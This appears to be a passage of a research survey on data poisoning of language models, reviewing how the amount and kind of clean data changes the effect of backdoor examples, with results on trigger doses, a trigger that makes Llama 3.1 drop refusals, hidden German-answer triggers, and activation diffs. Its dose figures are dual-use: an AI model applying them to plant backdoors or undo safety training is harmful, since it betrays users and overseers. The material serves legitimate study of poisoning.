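Minder and colleagues found that mixing in web pages weakened the activation traces of false facts, and clean data can weaken behaviour too. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) measured how often a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model mentioned a particular entity. Training on 2,000 anomalous and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as training on 4,000 anomalous and 6,000 clean ones. The effect depended on the fraction of anomalous examples, 40% in both cases, rather than their number. For a behaviour like this, adding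 clean data to a fixed number of anomalous examples lowers the fraction and so weakens the effect.

Clean data can also weaken an effect that the model has already learned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) inserted biased public comments into pretraining data and measured how often models preferred the answer those comments favoured. In a 65-million-parameter model, the preference rose by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens. After instruction tuning, the rises were 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. A hundredfold increase in the fraction therefore multiplied the effect by about six before instruction tuning and about four after it. Models ten to twenty times larger kept less than 15% of the original effect, compared with about 40% for the small model at the 0.1% fraction.

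Souly and colleagues saw a similar decline when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the anomalous examples first and ordinary instructions afterwards. After 100,000 ordinary examples, the behaviour had almost disappeared. Clean training before the anomalous examples also weakened their effect. Twenty anomalous examples were enough to teach the behaviour at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and the number needed at the end was higher after 10,000 examples than after 1,000. The team has no good explanation for this.

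### Near-constant doses in pretraining

The best-known evidence that the amount of clean data makes little difference comes from experiments in the same study, in which Souly and colleagues scattered the anomalous examples at random through the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger came before random tokens, and used three seeds for each combination.

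To test the behaviour, they compared the perplexity per token of the text each model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. They counted an increase of more than 50 as success. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase ended above 200 for every model size. With 100 documents, the behaviour didn't appear at any size.

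The number of anomalous documents needed to teach the behaviour therefore lay between 100 and 250 throughout. It could still have more than doubled within that range without the final results showing it. The learning curves reduce this uncertainty somewhat, because the behaviour emerged after similar numbers of anomalous documents at every size, especially in the runs with 500.

The comparison across sizes also varies model size and clean data together, since the largest models trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, as Lelle found when moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size could therefore strengthen the effect of the examples while clean data weakens it, and that the two could cancel out. To separate them, they trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and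 double the standard amount of text. The results were again similar, but this test covers only a fourfold range of clean data.

They also continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from checkpoints about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through its original pretraining. At a fixed learning rate, all three learned to switch to German after the trigger within four batches of anomalous data. This tests the effect of earlier clean data when the anomalous examples are very concentrated, with about 4,000 in a row. Timing may matter more in other settings, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity depends on training progress as well as model size.

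Carlini and Terzis (2021) found a similar result earlier for models that match images with captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, they trained such models on datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With 300 anomalous pairs, the effect of the trigger, a small patch on the image, was almost the same at every dataset size. With 75, the effect held steady in datasets of up to a million pairs and weakened in larger ones. The 300 pairs may have been more than enough to produce a strong effect, so that adding clean data barely weakened it.

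Carlini and Terzis measured how similar the network's vectors for two images became when both carried the patch. This measure reflects a model's internals more directly than a success rate does, but it compares inputs within one model, so it isn't a model diff. Souly and colleagues measured only outputs, so we can't tell whether 100 documents left their models internally unchanged or caused a change too small to affect the generated text.

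### Fine-tuning with more clean data

In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. When they mixed the anomalous examples evenly with the rest, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted this formula to the success rate, where $k$ is the dose and $n$ is the size of the dataset:

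$$\text{success rate}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}} .$$

By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 anomalous examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The required number therefore grows very slowly with dataset size. The formula's exact form is uncertain, because small changes in the data or in the permitted operations can produce a different one.

In this experiment, the team varied only the number of harmless instructions in the clean data. The clean data also included harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, and there was always one of these for each anomalous example. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean data has little effect when each anomalous example already has a matching contrasting example.

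A second experiment varied the amount of clean data that resembled the anomalous examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer questions in German when they included a trigger, while the clean examples were similar questions with English answers. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the trigger's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 anomalous examples. But even the smallest dataset had at least 900 clean examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when there are few clean examples to contrast with the anomalous ones.

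*SilentCall* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in 161 runs with different combinations of numbers of anomalous and ordinary conversations. No run with fewer than 750 anomalous conversations reached the paper's 90% success threshold, regardless of the number of ordinary ones. Even 750 anomalous conversations weren't reliably enough when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The ordinary conversations kept the model from showing the behaviour without the trigger. Their number ranged only from 795 to 3,181, so this is a narrower test of dilution than the GPT-3.5 experiment.

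### Clean data that strengthens the effect

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can determine whether the effect is strong or not visible at all. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. The same model, without the instruction, continued similar lists for users with other names or no name. The team then fine-tuned new copies of the model on these lists and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

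| Anomalous examples | Clean examples | Anomalous exposures | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0 | about 1,050,000 | 0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | at most 4% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 72% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 84% |

Training on 5,000 anomalous examples for as many steps as the largest of these mixtures (second row) still gave 0%, so longer training isn't the explanation. Using twenty times as many anomalous examples (third row) didn't make up for the lack of clean data either. The mixture of 5,000 anomalous and 100,000 clean examples produced no German answers on prompts with other names or no name.

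In the last two rows, ten passes over 5,000 anomalous examples had about the same effect as one pass over 50,000, with nearly equal numbers of steps. In this experiment, the number of exposures mattered more than the number of distinct examples.

In the fixed-total experiment described earlier, with 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7%, when 30% of the data was anomalous. The height of that peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate at 30% was only 36.7%, and the peak came at 35%.

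The effect seen with number lists also appeared in the experiment with archaic bird names, where Clarke and colleagues kept 600 anomalous examples and added 20,000 requests answered with names still in use. The share of answers in a 19th-century style rose from 8.1% to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B, and reached 77.3% for Gemma 3 4B. A Gemma run with 100 anomalous examples and the same total length reached only 7.7%. These rates are probably too high because the language model that scored the answers was lenient. A human reader checked a sample of the answers the model had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them.

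A small image classifier behaved similarly. Its anomalous data was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label 7. Without extra clean data, the trained network also labelled 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Training length was fixed, so the rate rose even though the network trained on each anomalous digit about 8 times instead of 38.

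### Contrast and the minimum dose

The clean examples have to resemble the anomalous ones for the model to answer in German. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the rate of German answers to 0%. Replacing half of them lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. Removing the names from every example also reduced the rate to 0% in all nine settings tested. If nothing distinguishes the clean lists from the anomalous examples, the model can't learn from them when to use German.

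The effect still requires enough anomalous examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 0% of Qwen3-8B's answers were German at a dose of 400, 18% at 500, 33% at 650 and 70% at 1,500. At doses near the minimum needed, too much clean data seemed to reduce the effect again. The table shows the highest rate each of two runs reached at a dose of 500.

| Clean examples | Anomalous examples per batch, on average | German answers in each run |
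|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 10%, 24% |
| 50,000 | 1.3 | 16%, 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0%, 6% |
| 200,000 | 0.32 | 0%, 2% |

Clarke and colleagues link the decline to batches that contain fewer than one anomalous example on average. The evidence is weak because results with 500 anomalous examples vary a lot. Three other runs with 500 anomalous and 100,000 clean examples had an average peak of 21%, higher than any average in the table. With 1,500 anomalous examples, the rate stayed between 42% and 62%, even when 400,000 clean examples reduced the average to 0.48 anomalous examples per batch.

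Learning doesn't always require an anomalous example in every batch. The GPT-3.5 experiment used batches of one example, and with 100,000 examples in total, fewer than one batch in a thousand was anomalous, but the model still learned. However, the anomalous examples in that experiment contained German answers, which are a much more direct signal than number lists.

### A regression model

Clarke and colleagues use a two-feature ridge regression to explain why contrast helps. One feature represents the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the other the trigger. The two always occur together in the anomalous data, so any division of the behaviour between them fits equally well. The penalty on large weights therefore determines the division.

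Suppose there are $k$ anomalous examples that show the behaviour at strength $\theta$, and $m$ clean ones that don't show it. Write $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ for the parts that the model attributes to the task and the trigger. Leaving out noise, training minimises

$$k(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+(a+qm)\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2 .$$

The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the anomalous one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constant $a$ is the penalty for attributing the behaviour to the task, and $c$ is the penalty for attributing it to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because a model represents the whole task more strongly than a single name and so needs a smaller weight change to link the task with the behaviour.

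Let $r$ be the part of $\theta$ left unexplained. Setting both derivatives to zero gives $kr=(a+qm)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{trig}}$. Solving for the share attributed to the trigger gives

$$L=\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+c/k+c/(a+qm)} .$$

In this model, ordinary chat questions contain the trigger but not the task, so only this share affects the answers. Without clean data, $L$ can't exceed $a/(a+c)$, however large the dose. With unlimited clean data of the right kind, $L$ approaches $k/(k+c)$, the same curve as in the earlier one-feature example.

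We can also use the regression to calculate the footprint in the weights, which the paper doesn't do. The squared norm of the weight change is proportional to $a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, with $q=1$. Footprints are scaled so that 5,000 examples alone have a footprint of 1.

| Dose | Clean examples | Share attributed to task | Share attributed to trigger | Relative footprint |
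|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 88% | 3% | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 96% | 3% | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 97% | 3% | 1.0 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.4% | 25% | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 76% | 4.3 |

Without clean data, the size of the diff hardly changes between 500 and 100,000 anomalous examples. With 100,000 clean examples, it triples between 500 and 5,000 anomalous examples. The trigger needs larger weight changes than the task does, so the diff is larger when clean data forces the model to rely on the trigger. In this toy model, the amount of clean data affects both the size of the diff and how it grows with the number of anomalous examples.

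The regression also suggests a way to reconcile the results of the different experiments. Once $qm$ is much larger than $c$, adding clean examples barely changes $L$. The GPT-3.5 runs may all have been in this range, while the number-list runs with little clean data were still in the range where $L$ rises as clean examples are added. Nobody has estimated $c$ for GPT-3.5, so this is only a possible explanation.

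A dose curve measured with one clean set therefore may not hold with another. The correctly labelled originals in Lelle's clean data provide almost ideal contrast. A dataset without them could produce a different learned dose and footprint at the same $k$. In the courier case, the 1,980 ordinary conversations could provide the contrast if the 20 anomalous ones share a feature the others lack, such as a region or a type of parcel.

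### What the regression doesn't explain

Some of the results contradict the regression. It predicts almost no effect from anomalous examples alone, but Gemma 3 4B began to answer in German after training on 50,000 of them, and at its peak, after 200,000, it did so every time. In another variant, the team added Michael's name to the prompts only after the German-speaking model had written the lists. Both Qwen and Gemma learned the behaviour from 30,000 of these examples without clean data. The regression cannot represent this difference between the variants.

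The regression also predicts that more examples of both kinds should always strengthen the effect. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher, 4,743 anomalous and 95,257 clean lists led to misaligned answers 70% of the time, compared with 26% for 150,000 of each. The regression has no batches, so it can't explain the decline at a dose of 500 either. It also leaves out the optimiser, although Gemma never learned to answer in German from the number lists when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

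The position of the peak is also hard to reconcile with the regression. At a fixed total, the regression predicts a peak at an anomalous fraction of $\sqrt q/(1+\sqrt q)$, which is 50% when $q=1$. A peak at 30% requires $q$ to be about 0.18, which seems low given that the clean and anomalous prompts came from the same templates. The regression is therefore more useful as a general explanation than for its numerical predictions.

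### Did the examples change the model when its answers didn't?

For two of the models trained on number lists, Clarke and colleagues also measured how activations differed from the original model's at the last token of each of 378 chat prompts. They defined a German direction as the average shift in the original model's activations when it is told to answer in German. At layer 34, that shift has a length of 736. The last projection in the table is calculated from the reported length and cosine.

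| Training data | Name in prompt | Length of mean difference | Projection on German direction | German answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 anomalous | Michael | 230 | 100 | 0% |
| 100,000 anomalous | Other names | 194 | 51 | 0% |
| 5,000 anomalous, 100,000 clean | Michael | 708 | 600 | 74% |
| 5,000 anomalous, 100,000 clean | Other names | 207 | about 29 | 0% |

The model trained only on anomalous lists never answered in German, but when the prompt mentioned Michael, its activations moved about 14% of the full shift towards German. The model trained on the mixture had a twentieth as many anomalous examples, but its activations moved six times as far in that direction. The activations show the same pattern as the behaviour, although this comparison uses only one model of each kind.

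Without a control trained only on clean lists, we can't tell how much of the smaller shift came from the anomalous content. The projection was twice as large for Michael as for other names, which suggests an effect specific to him, but a control trained on ordinary lists with Michael's name would be a better test.

The measurement also used 100,000 anomalous examples, so it doesn't show whether 5,000 alone changed the activations. For the weights, the team checked only the directions of the change, in models trained with five triggers. The main directions were no closer to the language directions than random ones were. The paper doesn't report how the size of the weight change depends on the amount of clean data.

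The digit classifier results suggest that an effect missing from one test may appear on other inputs. After training without extra clean digits, the classifier seldom labeled a patched 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7, but it labeled 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s. The anomalous examples had changed the network a great deal, but the test on patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s mostly missed the change. For the 5,000 number lists, the equivalent check would compare the model with a matched control on new number-list prompts, where the regression predicts most of the change will appear.
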